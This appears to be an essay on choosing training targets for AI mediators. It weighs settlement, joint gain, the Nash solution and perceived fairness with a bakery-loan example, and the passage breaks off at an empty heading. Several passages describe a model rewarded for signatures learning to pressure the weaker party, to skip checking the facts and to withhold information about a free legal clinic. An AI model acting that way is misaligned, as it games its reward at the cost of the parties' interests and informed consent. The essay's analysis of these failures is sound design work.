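# What an AI conflict-resolution system should optimize for

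## Mediation and how an AI system is trained for it

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute but has no power to impose an outcome. The Singapore Convention, a United Nations treaty on international settlements reached through mediation, describes the mediator as "lacking the authority to impose a solution". Mediators work on divorces, quarrels between colleagues, business disputes and small debts. Software has begun to do parts of this work. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, describe tools ranging from eBay's automated process for unhappy buyers and sellers to language models that choose and word a mediator's interventions.

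Training an AI system to mediate requires a numerical score, so its developers have to decide what that score should measure. A human mediator can do good work for a whole career without fully settling what mediation should aim for.

For example, Ana and Ben own a bakery together. Ana once lent Ben $12,000. She says he never repaid it, and he says he did. A bank record shows that Ben is right, but neither has looked it up. They must keep working together whatever happens. If they cannot agree, their alternative is small claims court, provided the local court hears claims of that size.

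### Who decides

Ana and Ben have several ways to end the dispute, and the ways differ mainly in who gets to decide what. *Comparing ADR Processes*, a United States government guide (ADR stands for alternative dispute resolution), orders them by how much control the parties keep. For the bakery the order comes out like this:

| Process | Who runs it | Who decides the facts and the law | Who decides the outcome |
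|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| Mediation | The mediator | Ana and Ben | Ana and Ben |
| Non-binding arbitration | An arbitrator, by agreed procedures | The arbitrator | Ana and Ben |
| Binding arbitration | An arbitrator, by agreed procedures | The arbitrator | The arbitrator |
| Court judgment | The court | A judge or jury | The judge |

A mediator controls little beyond the conversation, which Ana or Ben can end at any time. A judge would have to rule on whether Ben paid in order to decide the claim, but nobody in a mediation has to make that ruling. The New York Courts suggest mediation particularly for relatives, neighbours and business partners, but warn that it may not suit a dispute in which one side has much more power than the other.

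Whether Ana should accept an offer depends on what she can expect without one. Negotiators call this her BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement. According to CRInfo (2003), a reference site on conflict, Roger Fisher and William Ury coined the term in 1981 to mean the best a person can do if the other side refuses to negotiate. A plainer name is the walk-away alternative. In *What is BATNA*, Subramanian counts it among the most important pieces of information negotiators look for.

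Suppose Ana thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning $12,000 in court, Ben puts her chances at 20 percent, and a case would cost each of them $500 in fees and lost working time. Ana's walk-away alternative is worth 0.6 × $12,000 − $500, or $6,700. Ben expects court to cost him 0.2 × $12,000 + $500, or $2,900. If money is all they care about, Ana should refuse anything less than $6,700 and Ben should refuse to pay more than $2,900, so no payment suits them both.

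Once they have both read the bank record, Ana can expect to win nothing. Going to court would leave each of them $500 worse off, so if she drops the claim, they save $1,000 between them. That $1,000 is the joint gain, which is how much better off the parties are together than under their walk-away alternatives. It excludes any strain a lawsuit would put on two people who share a kitchen.

Mediators often work on such estimates in a caucus, a private meeting between the mediator and one side. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026), in *MedAIting with the Mediators*, interviewed 21 professional mediators, and 13 brought up caucusing. A caucus lets a party talk without losing face or admitting something in front of a person they distrust, and it lets the mediator ask blunt questions, such as "Could you actually pay this?" The interviewees who handled small claims and workplace cases typically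 kept everyone in one room, while those who handled business, family and divorce cases more often kept the parties apart.

*The Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) bars a mediator from repeating what Ben says in a caucus unless Ben consents. The American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution approved the standards.

### Three styles of mediator

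Mediators disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how far their role extends. *Styles of Mediation* (Zumeta, about 2000) gives the usual account of the three camps.

Problem-solving mediation, which most practitioners call facilitative, aims at an agreement that meets both sides' interests. The mediator asks questions, looks for the needs behind each side's demands and helps the parties generate options, but offers no opinion on who would win. In the textbook example, which one of Garcia Ayala's interviewees retold, two people want the same orange, but one needs the pulp and the other the rind, so both can get everything they need. Facilitative mediators prefer to meet with the parties together, with regular caucuses.

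In evaluative mediation, the mediator gives an opinion on the merits of the case or on how a judge or jury would likely decide it. The practice grew out of judges' settlement conferences, and most evaluative mediators are lawyers. They point out the weaknesses in each side's case and sometimes recommend terms, mostly while moving between the parties, who sit in separate rooms.

Transformative mediation aims to change how the parties deal with each other, whether or not they settle. Bush and Folger named the approach in *The Promise of Mediation* (2005), first published in 1994. The mediator meets with the parties together and follows their lead on both the structure of the conversation and its outcome.

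A facilitative mediator might ask Ana and Ben what each would need to trust the bakery's accounts again. An evaluative mediator would ask what proof Ben could show a judge. A transformative mediator would let them drift from the loan to who always gets stuck with the four o'clock shift. The government guide recommends evaluative mediation for disputes where the contract is finished and only money or time is at stake. Ana and Ben are arguing about money, but they are still partners, so it is not obvious which kind of mediation they need.

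The labels have had legal consequences. Zumeta reports that a Michigan Supreme Court rule that took effect in August 2000 let judges order people into facilitative processes but not evaluative ones. In 1997, a Florida committee could not settle whether mediators may evaluate a case. The rule that followed in 2000 let them give information and advice they were qualified to give, provided they stayed impartial and preserved the parties' self-determination.

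*Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques* (Riskin, 1996) places mediators on a grid with two axes. One runs from facilitative to evaluative, and the other from a narrow definition of the problem to a broad one. For the bakery, a narrow definition is "did Ben repay the $12,000?" and a broad one is "how do these two handle money, and each other?" A questionnaire in the newsletter *Alternatives* lets mediators find their own place on the grid and quotes Riskin's description of each of its four quadrants.

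An evaluative-narrow mediator typically begins by carefully studying the documents. A facilitative-narrow mediator probably will not ask for any, and instead uses questions, generally in caucus, to make the parties realistic about their chances. In Ana and Ben's dispute, the evaluative-narrow mediator is therefore much more likely to find the bank record, though a good question about proof might lead Ben to look for it himself.

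Riskin classified mediation along two axes, but most people remember only the facilitative–evaluative one. *Has the Evaluative Label Outlived Its Usefulness* (2013), a post on the Kluwer Mediation Blog, points out that he began with the other, which concerns the purpose of the mediation. Anyone choosing a training target for an AI mediator is deciding what its mediation is for.

Riskin later criticised the grid himself and revised it in *Decisionmaking in Mediation* (2003). Lande (2021), in *We Should Replace Mediation Models with a Unified Conceptual Framework*, argues that the style labels rest on false assumptions, give mediators poor guidance, and should be dropped. He has a point, since most mediators, according to Zumeta, mix techniques to fit the case. The labels are still a convenient shorthand for different ideas of what a mediator should do.

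### How training works

An AI mediator of the current kind is a language model: a program that takes the conversation so far, assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Instructions alone will get a general-purpose model to behave like a mediator. Training changes the probabilities themselves. The method that matters here, reinforcement learning, is a loop:

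1. The model mediates a dispute. The parties can be real people, or they can be other language models with parts to play, one holding Ana's story and the lowest figure she would take, the other holding Ben's. Simulated parties are cheap, and a developer can run thousands of quarrels in a day.
2. A scoring procedure turns the conversation into a number, the reward.
3. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings so that what it wrote in high-scoring conversations becomes more probable and what it wrote in low-scoring ones becomes less so.
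4. The adjusted model mediates again.

Suppose the model mediates the bakery dispute eight times, and the reward is 1 for a signed agreement and 0 for anything else. Six runs end in a signed agreement, so the average reward is 0.75. One common scheme subtracts that average from each run's reward, which gives +0.25 for the six successes and −0.75 for the two failures. The algorithm then raises or lowers the probability of the words the model used in each run, in proportion to that run's result.

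Suppose the model proposed splitting the difference in the six successes. In the two failures, it asked whether anyone had checked with the bank, Ben went to look, and the session ended without a signature. The arithmetic of the update will make the model ask about the bank less often, even if no one intends that.

The number can come from several places. In the example a simple rule supplies it. People can supply it by rating conversations, but people are slow and expensive, so developers commonly collect a limited set of ratings and use them to build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people would rate an output. In the standard version, raters see two replies and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the predicted chance that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

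1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two replies with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred over the other, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73 percent. Once the reward model fits the ratings reasonably well, it can score any number of replies that no person has read.

This is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Garcia Ayala and colleagues note, as one of its limits, that raters use their own discretion, so their ratings bring inconsistent and sometimes conflicting values into the system. This problem seems acute in mediation, where Ana and Ben may give the same sentence opposite ratings.

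An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores another system's performance. Developers give it the transcript and a written standard to score against, such as "did the mediator treat both sides evenly?" This method requires no new human ratings, but the scores are only as good as the judge's interpretation of the standard.

### Goal, proxy and reward

A goal is something the designers want to be true in the world, such as Ana and Ben working well together a year from now. Training cannot wait a year for each score, so the designers choose a proxy measure, something measurable that stands in for the goal. It might be each partner's answer to "could you work with this person?" at the end of the session. The reward is the number that training pushes up. It could be that answer, a reward model's prediction of it, or a blend such as 0.7 × (agreement signed) + 0.3 × (average answer,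 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Each step can introduce error. The answer given at the end of the session may poorly predict how the following year goes, and the reward model may poorly predict that answer. Garcia Ayala and colleagues add that as AI systems become more capable, they often satisfy a reward function in ways that damage the human values it is meant to represent.

Developers can also use a measure only to test a finished system, without putting it into the reward. The measure then influences the model much less, because it affects which version they release, not every sentence the model learns to write. A claim that an AI mediator "optimizes" fairness may refer to either use.

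Under the Model Standards, a human mediator should not accept a fee that depends on the result of the mediation or the amount of the settlement. Giving an AI system a reward of 1 for every signed agreement makes its reward depend on the result in the same way.

### Five candidate goals

The mediators whom Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed did not all count agreements. One of them, Mae, called it success if the two people could go back to "either a pleasant or neutral relationship". An AI system may also answer to several people at once, among them the parties, a human mediator, the institution that hosts the process and the client who pays for it, and any order of priority will disappoint somebody. Five goals come up again and again:

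- **Settlement.** The parties reach an agreement, preferably one with a large joint gain; the usual measure is the settlement rate, the share of mediated disputes that end in an agreement.
- **Perceived fairness.** Both parties say that the process and the outcome were fair.
- **Better relations.** The parties deal with each other better afterwards, whether or not they settled.
- **Truth and legal rights.** The outcome fits what actually happened and what the law entitles each party to.
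- **Autonomy.** Each party has free and informed control over whether to agree and to what, which mediators call self-determination.

One possible settlement of the bakery dispute shows how these measures can give different results. Suppose the mediator persuades both partners that the court could go either way. At even odds, Ana should accept anything above $5,500 and Ben should pay anything below $6,500, so they settle on $6,000. This counts as a full success in the settlement rate. The joint gain is $1,000, the same as if Ana had dropped the claim, because the $6,000 only moves from one partner to the other. Both may well call the result fair, since each gave up half. Their relations may improve, at least until one of them checks the old bank statements. Judged by the facts, the outcome is wrong by $6,000. As for autonomy, nobody forced Ben to sign, but he signed without information he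 could have got by asking his bank.

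## The case for settlement and joint gain

The best-known argument for this goal comes from Fisher and Ury's negotiation book *Getting to Yes* (first published in 1981), which advises people in a dispute to stop trading demands ("positions") and look for the reasons behind them ("interests"). In one of its examples, retold in the LitCharts study guide, two men in a library quarrel over a window. One wants it open for the air, and the other wants it shut because of the draft. The librarian opens a window in the next room.

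Ana's position is that Ben owes her $12,000, and Ben's is that he owes her nothing. No figure in between will please them both. Their interests leave more room for agreement. Ana may need cash before the rent is due, and she may be sick of getting up at three to light the ovens. Ben may mind the money less than being treated as a cheat. A problem-solving mediator tries to draw out these interests.

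Where interests really conflict, Fisher and Ury recommend looking for an outside standard. In a sample dialogue from the book, an insurance adjuster offers $13,600 for a lost car, and the owner keeps asking how he arrived at the figure. The adjuster finds the same make and model on sale for $14,800, but that car has 49,000 miles on it and the owner's had 25,000. The adjuster's own price book values the difference at $1,650, which raises the figure to $16,450 before the owner asks about extras.

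### What a signature shows

People who are free to refuse a deal generally sign it only if they expect to do worse without it. Fisher and Ury, in a passage that CRInfo quotes, measure any proposed agreement against the alternative of walking away. Ana's and Ben's signatures are therefore evidence that the deal is better for each of them than their alternative.

Under this argument from consent, the mediator does not have to decide what is good for Ana or how much an apology is worth to her, because she makes those judgments herself. The law professor Carrie Menkel-Meadow, quoted in *Counseling about More Than the Law*, was attracted to problem-solving negotiation because it "returns the solution of the problem to the client". This should also appeal to anyone training an AI mediator, since a model can look for an agreement that two bakers will both sign even though nobody has a theory of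 the ideal outcome for them.

A signature is also easy to observe. By the end of the session the parties have either signed or not, and nobody has to fill in a questionnaire or take a follow-up call a year later.

### The settlement zone

Sebenius states in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that a deal can be acceptable to both sides only if each prefers it to its no-deal alternative. The two alternatives therefore set the range of possible deals, which negotiators call the zone of possible agreement. In an example from *Zone of Possible Agreement*, published by the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, a job candidate would accept $70,000 or more and the employer would pay up to $75,000, so both would accept any salary in that range.

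Ana and Ben had no zone with the figures in the first section. Now suppose their expectations are closer and court costs more. Ana still puts her chance of winning the $12,000 at 60 percent, but Ben puts it at 40 percent, and the case would cost each of them $1,500.

- Ana expects court to bring her 0.6 × $12,000 − $1,500 = $5,700, so she accepts anything above that.
- Ben expects court to cost him 0.4 × $12,000 + $1,500 = $6,300, so he pays anything below that.

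The zone is $600 wide. At the midpoint, $6,000, each of them does $300 better than they expect to do in court.

A zone exists whenever the combined costs of going to court are larger than the gap between the two estimates multiplied by the amount at stake. Here the costs are $3,000 and the gap is worth 0.2 × $12,000, or $2,400, which leaves a zone of $600. With the earlier figures, the costs were $1,000 and the gap was worth $4,800, so there was no zone.

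Ana and Ben each think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, so at least one of them is too optimistic. Such optimism is normal. *Bargaining and Compromise* (Luban, 1985) cites experiments by the negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa in which people consistently valued their own case too favourably, even when Raiffa had told them to be disinterested. If the partners agreed on the odds, whatever those were, they would see that settling saves them $3,000 between them, the full cost of the lawsuit. Because they disagree, the saving looks $2,400 smaller to them. A mediator can make agreement more likely by bringing the two estimates together. The bank record would do this at once, but the partners would then settle for a very different amount.

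### Why joint gain is the finer target

So far, the settlement has involved only money, but according to the Program on Negotiation, few disputes leave the parties with only price to negotiate. Suppose Ana works most of the four o'clock shifts, and Ben, who wakes early anyway, offers to take two of them a week for the next year. That is worth $2,000 to Ana and costs Ben the equivalent of $500. With the shifts in the deal, Ana would accept any payment above $3,700, and Ben would pay anything below $5,800. At the new midpoint of $4,750, each is $1,050 better off than in court.

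A trade like this can also make settlement possible when no payment alone would be acceptable to both sides. If Ben put Ana's chances at 30 percent, he would pay at most $5,100, which is less than she would take. If the deal also includes the shifts, any payment between $3,700 and $4,600 suits them both.

The table below goes back to Ben's estimate of 40 percent and measures each gain against that partner's own walk-away alternative.

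| Deal | Counts as a settlement | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pays $6,000 | Yes | $300 | $300 | $600 |
| Ben pays $4,750 and takes the shifts | Yes | $1,050 | $1,050 | $2,100 |
| Ben pays $3,750 and takes the shifts | Yes | $50 | $2,050 | $2,100 |
| Ben pays $3,000 | Yes | −$2,700 | $3,300 | $600 |
| No deal | No | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The settlement rate counts all four deals equally, and this matters in training. Suppose a model mediates the dispute eight times and gets a signature every time, five times for $6,000 and three times for $4,750 with the shifts. If the reward is 1 for a signature, every run earns the average reward and the model learns nothing. If the reward is the joint gain, the average is $1,162.50. The runs with the shifts score $937.50 above it and the others $562.50 below, so the model will ask about shifts more often.

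Joint gain can also be negative. By the partners' own estimates in the first section, any cash settlement has a joint gain of $2,900 − $6,700 = −$3,800. A model rewarded for signatures would still have an incentive to get the partners to sign one.

The drawback is that joint gain depends on private numbers. A developer who simulates the parties already knows these numbers, but real people have to supply them and have reasons to misstate them. CRInfo advises negotiators with a weak alternative to keep it hidden. Ana might tell the mediator in a caucus that she would take $5,700, or she might say $8,000 in the hope of getting more.

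### The Nash bargaining solution

The fourth row of the table shows another problem. Ana does much worse than she expects to do in court, yet the joint gain is the same $600 as in the first row, because a sum doesn't depend on who gets what.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula that is not. Among all the deals that leave neither side worse off than its alternative, the Nash bargaining solution picks the one with the largest product of the two gains:

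(value of the deal to Ana − value of her alternative) × (value of the deal to Ben − value of his alternative).

A payment of $6,000 gives a product of 300 × 300, or 90,000. A payment of $5,750 gives 50 × 550, or 27,500, although the joint gain is the same. With the shifts included, $4,750 gives 1,050 × 1,050, or 1,102,500, and $3,750 gives only 102,500. The product rises when the total gain is larger or more evenly split.

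Nash derived the product from four conditions and proved that no other rule meets them all:

1. The chosen deal leaves no gain unclaimed: no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
2. If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
3. The units in which each side's satisfaction is measured make no difference.
4. Removing deals that the rule would not have chosen anyway does not change its choice.

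He also assumed that both parties are rational, that each knows what the other wants, and that they can mix deals, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between two of them. Ana and Ben do not fully meet these assumptions. Game theorists have argued most about the fourth condition, and in 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival formula that drops it.

The third condition may be more troubling for a mediator. Because the units make no difference, the rule never compares how much Ana needs the money with how much Ben does. Luban describes a well-known case in which two people, Rich and Poor, can have $1,000 if they agree how to divide it. Rich offers Poor $100 and threatens to walk away, and Poor accepts. If each dollar is worth the same to both of them, the Nash solution is $500 each, which seems much fairer. But the first hundred dollars may matter far more to Poor than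 the ninth hundred. If Poor's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money while Rich's grows in proportion to it, the solution gives Poor only $333 and Rich $667, because Poor needs the money more.

A party with a worse alternative to settling also gets a worse settlement. If a lawsuit would cost Ana $3,500 instead of $1,500 because she would have to pay someone to cover her shifts, her minimum drops to $3,700 and the Nash payment without the shift trade falls from $6,000 to $5,000.

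### What mediation saves

The practical half of the case is that mediation produces more settlements, sooner and at lower cost. *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* (Lawrence, Nugent and Scarfone, 2007), written for the Department of Justice Canada, pooled evaluations of 37 mediation programs. The programs handled contract cases and torts (claims for injury or damage), and about two-thirds were American. Every evaluation had a comparison group, most often cases that were litigated or adjudicated.

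| Outcome | Programs | Average effect of mediation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases settled | 20 | +0.11 | +0.05 to +0.17 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 15 | +0.10 | +0.04 to +0.16 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 11 | +0.13 | +0.03 to +0.24 |
| Perceived fairness | 10 | +0.14 | +0.04 to +0.24 |
| Length of case | 27 | 5.0 months shorter | 1.7 to 8.3 months |
| Staff time per case | 13 | 61 hours less | 34 to 89 hours |
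| Cost per case | 20 | C$16,220 less | C$7,818 to C$24,623 |

The first four effects are phi coefficients, which measure the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, such as whether a case was mediated and whether it settled. Zero means no association, and 1 would mean that every mediated case settled and no other case did. Lawrence and colleagues read +0.11 as an 11 percent improvement. That is about right if the two groups are equal in size and half of all cases settle, since 55.5 percent of mediated cases would then settle, compared with 44.5 percent of the rest. If 80 percent of all cases settle instead, the same coefficient means a gap of about 9 percentage points.

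Either way the effect is modest, probably because most lawsuits would settle without mediation. Luban points out that lawyers settle the vast majority of them by negotiation.

The result also depends on the comparison group. In the ten programs that assigned cases at random, the Department of Justice Canada analysis found an effect on settlement of +0.12. In eight programs that compared mediated cases with cases that qualified for mediation but were litigated instead, the effect was +0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Lawrence and colleagues consider those litigated cases the best comparison group, but random assignment is better evidence because it rules out the possibility that parties with easier cases choose mediation. Still, it would be rash to promise a court 11 more settlements per hundred cases.

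The savings vary just as much. Resolution Systems Institute's *General Civil*, a collection of summaries of court studies, describes a California pilot mediation program. Larger civil cases in the program closed sooner in Fresno (348 days instead of 398) and San Diego (310 instead of 329), but not in two other counties. In an Indiana study, mediated cases took more than twice as long as the others, but they finished four months earlier once the researcher excluded uncontested and easy cases. Participants in Georgia, where the parties paid the mediator, thought mediation had saved them no time and cost them more.

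A program in Washington, DC, shows that a settlement rate can easily overstate what a mediator achieved. Of 4,083 cases the court assigned to mediation, 78 percent settled, but 45 percent settled before any session, 12 percent at the session and 21 percent afterwards. The researchers suggest that the prospect of mediation pushed some parties to settle early, which is a benefit but not a result of the mediator's skill. An AI mediator rewarded only for agreements signed at the end of the session would get no credit for the 21 percent that settled later, even though it may have helped some of those parties settle.

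Lawrence and colleagues could not tell whether problem-solving mediation does better than other kinds, and 14 of the 37 programs did not report a style. *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (1992) provides more direct evidence, from observations of 73 hearings at two community centres in New York State. Agreement and immediate satisfaction were more likely when the parties worked on the problem together, and less likely when they were hostile. Mediators did better when they showed empathy, structured the discussion and got people thinking. Displaying expertise and asking embarrassing questions did not help. Nobody assigned the parties to cooperate, so some of the disputes in which they did may have been easier to settle, but the pattern is what Fisher and Ury would expect.

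The Canadian analysis is also good evidence that settlement is easy to measure. Twenty programs supplied usable comparisons of settlement, but only one supplied a usable comparison of long-term satisfaction. Follow-up studies would have to determine how agreements affect people later.

### When consent proves little

Ana's signature shows that, when she signed, she preferred the deal to the alternative she thought she had. Suppose a mediator persuades her that her chance of winning in court is 40 percent instead of 60. Her minimum falls from $5,700 to $3,300, and the zone grows from $600 to $3,000. The mediator has helped her if 40 percent is the better estimate, but the settlement rate goes up even if it isn't.

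Pressure has a similar effect. By the fourth hour, Ana might give up $500 just to go home, and would then sign for $5,200. Luban quotes a finding from bargaining research: "bargainers who demand little will usually reach agreement, but achieve low profit". A mediator who wants only signatures can get them by pressing whichever partner gives way more easily.

Poor's case is harder, because Poor understands the offer and is better off with $100 than with nothing. The consent is genuine, but most people would still call the deal outrageous, as Luban does. He complains that social scientists often count a negotiation as a success if it produces any agreement, however lopsided, even though a negotiation may succeed because the parties walk away. Fiss, in *Against Settlement*, extends such doubts into an objection to settling lawsuits at all.

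Fisher and Ury can fairly reply that they never recommended agreement on any terms. Their table of bargaining styles lists "agreement" as the goal of the soft bargainer, who makes concessions to keep the peace. Their own goal is a "wise outcome". LitCharts' *Wise Agreement Quotes in Getting to Yes* reproduces their definition of a wise agreement as one that meets each side's legitimate interests as far as possible, settles conflicting interests fairly, lasts, and takes the community into account. They ask for a wise agreement only "if agreement is possible". Joint gain covers a good part of the first requirement and very little of the others, so a developer who rewards joint gain and cites *Getting to Yes* has adopted perhaps a third of the book's standard.

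They are less convincing on how to divide what there is. The law professor James J. White objected that the book misses the distribution of value, which he saw as what really happens in a negotiation. The blog post *The Over-Emphasis on Integrative Negotiation Pedagogy* recalls Fisher answering, more or less, that he wrote about the world as he wished it to be. Outside standards help when both sides accept the same one. Luban worries that each side will propose whichever standard favours it, and that they will then need another standard to choose between the two. Ana and Ben have no equivalent of a car dealer's price book for a disputed loan.

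A problem-solver can say that blocking the deal would leave Poor with nothing, and that Poor needs a better alternative to the deal. Fisher and Ury, quoted by LitCharts, argue that the more easily people can walk away, the more they can affect the outcome, so they advise the weaker side to improve its alternative before it bargains.

This is sound advice, but a reward for settlement would train an AI mediator not to give it. Suppose a free legal clinic could cut Ana's court costs from $1,500 to $500. Her minimum would rise to $6,700, above the $6,300 Ben is willing to pay, so they could no longer settle on money alone. A model that mentioned the clinic would lose the settlement and the reward for it. Joint gain is a better guide here only if the developer measures it against the alternative Ana could have had with the clinic's help, and the model might be the only participant with information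 about the clinic.

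## The case for fairness as the parties see it

In the 1980s, New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to a short arbitration hearing, whose result either side could reject. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reports that cases then took longer than before because people took the hearing instead of settling privately. Few of these cases would have gone to trial even without the program, but the share settled privately fell from 92 percent to 45 percent. In surveys, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money.

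The program failed if judged by its settlement rate, but it did rather well if judged by what the parties wanted. Its success by that second standard shows the main attraction of perceived fairness as a goal. The research behind this goal is called procedural justice, the study of how people judge the way others handle their disputes.

### Control over the process and the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this research in the 1970s. They distinguished process control, influence over which evidence and arguments come up, from decision control, influence over the outcome. When Ana and Ben bargain, they have both. In mediation they keep decision control but give up some process control, since the mediator may steer them to discuss the loan before the shifts. At an adversarial trial they give up decision control but still choose what to present.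 If a judge both investigates and decides the case, they have neither kind of control.

Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students, leaving out words like "lawyer" and "judge", and asked which was fairest. A strong majority chose the adversarial one. Later studies found the same in European countries whose courts use judge-led investigation, while people in Asian countries tended to split between the adversarial procedure and mediation. Many people will apparently hand over the decision if they can still make their case. Thibaut and Walker gave a practical explanation, that whoever controls the evidence has a better chance of a good result.

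People differ about which procedure they want. Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994), in *And Justice for All*, asked 309 Berkeley students to imagine a quarrel over a debt or an insult, and the students preferred persuasion and negotiation. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 litigants in California, Oregon and Utah and found that they preferred to give a third party control and have a lawyer speak for them. They least liked procedures in which they would talk freely with the other side, which is most of what a mediator offers. Among the students, however, perceived fairness was the best predictor of preference across four ethnic groups and both sexes. Training an AI mediator toward perceived fairness would at least target a criterion people use when they choose a procedure themselves.

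### Losing after a fair hearing

People accept a bad result more readily when they think the process was fair. MacCoun's review includes evidence from criminal defendants with long prison sentences, but evidence from people who could still reject the result is more useful for mediation. In 1993, Lind, Kulik, Ambrose and Park pooled data on compulsory, non-binding arbitration in federal courts in nine states. Perceived fairness predicted whether litigants accepted the arbitrator's award more strongly than the size of the award did, with standardized coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20 respectively. With the other factors in the model held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness went with a rise of 0.47 standard deviations in acceptance.

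Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review of 45 studies found that the process typically matters most when the outcome is poor, which is when a mediator needs help. If the bank record turns up, Ana will have to give up a claim she has believed for months, and she will probably do so more gracefully if somebody has let her explain why she believed it.

However, people may accept a result without acting on it. Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians who had dealt with the police or the courts. Trust in the authority and fair treatment predicted acceptance with coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32, but compliance with coefficients of only 0.12 and 0.06. Most of this field research is also correlational, so some people may call a process fair because they had already accepted the result.

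### Standing and respect

From the late 1980s, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation of why process matters. People depend on groups that can also exclude or exploit them, so they watch for signs of where they stand. They look for a neutral procedure, a trustworthy third party, and polite, dignified treatment, which shows them that they count. If a mediator keeps cutting Ana off, she may lose an argument she could have won, and she also learns that the mediator doesn't think much of her.

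Lind, MacCoun and colleagues (1989), in *Perception of Justice*, interviewed 286 people with fairly small personal injury cases in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Maryland. The litigants considered trials and arbitration hearings fairer than settlements negotiated between the two sides. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (1990) suggests this was because they felt a hearing treated their case with more respect. Perceived dignity explained more of the variation in their satisfaction with the outcome than how long the case lasted or what it cost them.

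Findings about courts may not fully apply to AI mediators, for two reasons. Courtesy has more effect when it comes from a member of one's own group, and it is unclear whose regard a language model's courtesy would express. In mediation, the opponent also has the power to say yes. Irvine (2020), in *What Do ‘Lay’ People Know About Justice?*, interviewed five people who had tried mediation for small claims in Glasgow and Edinburgh. They cared more about whether the other side listened than whether the mediator did. Five people is a very small sample, but a developer could easily add "Did Ben listen to you?" to the questions about the mediator.

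### A say that changes nothing

If people value a say only because it might get them a better result, a useless say should do nothing for them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in 1990 with students in a simulated job, where an experimenter set the workload. They assigned the students at random to one of three conditions:

- **No say.** The students had no chance to comment on the workload.
- **A say before the decision.** The experimenter described a demanding schedule as tentative, listened to the students' opinions and then announced an easier one.
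- **A say after the decision.** The experimenter announced the demanding schedule, told the students it was final, invited their comments anyway, and then repeated the schedule in a calm and reassuring tone.

The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, though they also got the lighter schedule. Those who spoke after the decision still rated the procedure fairer than the students with no say did. They also felt they had more control, even though the experimenter had told them plainly that they had none.

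Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, point out a weakness in such experiments. People who speak after a decision often think their words may still affect it. Hildreth and colleagues therefore asked people directly what they expected. In their first experiment, 129 students listed uses for a cardboard box, and the more creative half of those present would win $5. Some students then wrote an argument for their own creativity. The others were told that the experimenters were skipping this step, and wrote about their hometowns instead.

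Half the students would win whatever anyone wrote, so giving everybody a say could not raise the average chance of winning, but it did raise expectations. On a scale combining six questions about their prospects, students with a say averaged 0.21 and the others −0.30, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. Students with a say also rated the process slightly fairer, at 6.88 against 6.48 on an eight-point scale. Hope of winning does not seem to have made the process look fairer. Expectations and fairness ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.035), and a formal test showed no sign that the first explained the second.

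The second experiment, with 355 people, separated refusing someone a say from never raising the subject.

| Condition | Fairness of the process | Feeling valued |
|---|---|---|
| A say | 6.58 | 5.63 |
| Nobody mentions a say | 6.28 | 5.49 |
| The experimenter refuses a say | 6.09 | 5.23 |

Feeling valued helped explain why people with a say rated the process fairer than people who were refused one, as Lind and Tyler would expect. It did not explain the gap between the first two rows. The outcome also still mattered once people knew the results. Winning then moved their reactions to the whole experience by 0.66 points, compared with about 0.3 for having a say.

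The rise in expectations could be a problem for a mediator. In the earlier example with court costs of $1,500 each, Ana and Ben both thought they had a 60 percent chance of winning, which left a settlement zone of $600. Suppose a sympathetic hearing raises each partner's confidence to 63 percent. Ana now wants at least 0.63 × $12,000 − $1,500 = $6,060, and Ben will pay at most 0.37 × $12,000 + $1,500 = $5,940, so the settlement zone disappears. A creativity contest is very different from a dispute between bakery partners, and a good mediator would also test each side's optimism, but listening well may sometimes prevent a settlement.

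### What the surveys ask

"Fairness" in a survey can refer to several judgments, which the questions in these studies keep apart.

| Judgment | A question that asks about it | What Ana might answer after settling for $6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | "How fairly would you say you were treated in today's session?" (Hildreth and colleagues) | Very fairly |
| Fairness of the outcome | "Did you get justice?" (Irvine) | No, he owed me $12,000 |
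| Satisfaction with the experience | "How much did you enjoy participating in this session?" (Hildreth and colleagues) | Not much, but I'm glad it's over |

A favourable outcome is also different from a fair one. Ben might think $6,000 is worth paying to end the dispute and still call it unfair, because he has already paid once.

People's judgments of process and outcome overlap in practice. MacCoun cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.64 between them, so they share about 41 percent of their variance. In Hildreth's second experiment, fairness of the process correlated at 0.78 with general reactions to the experience, including how much people liked the experimenter. But in studies of employees, the fairness of the process better predicted attitudes to supervisors, while the fairness of the outcome better predicted satisfaction with pay. A developer who averages everything into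 one satisfaction score can't tell whether to improve how the mediator treats people or what it proposes.

People's views of a procedure also depend on when they are asked. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choose a procedure for what they might gain from it, but judge it afterwards by how they were treated. MacCoun does not think either view is obviously the true one. A rating collected at the end of a session records only the later view.

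### Whose judgment counts

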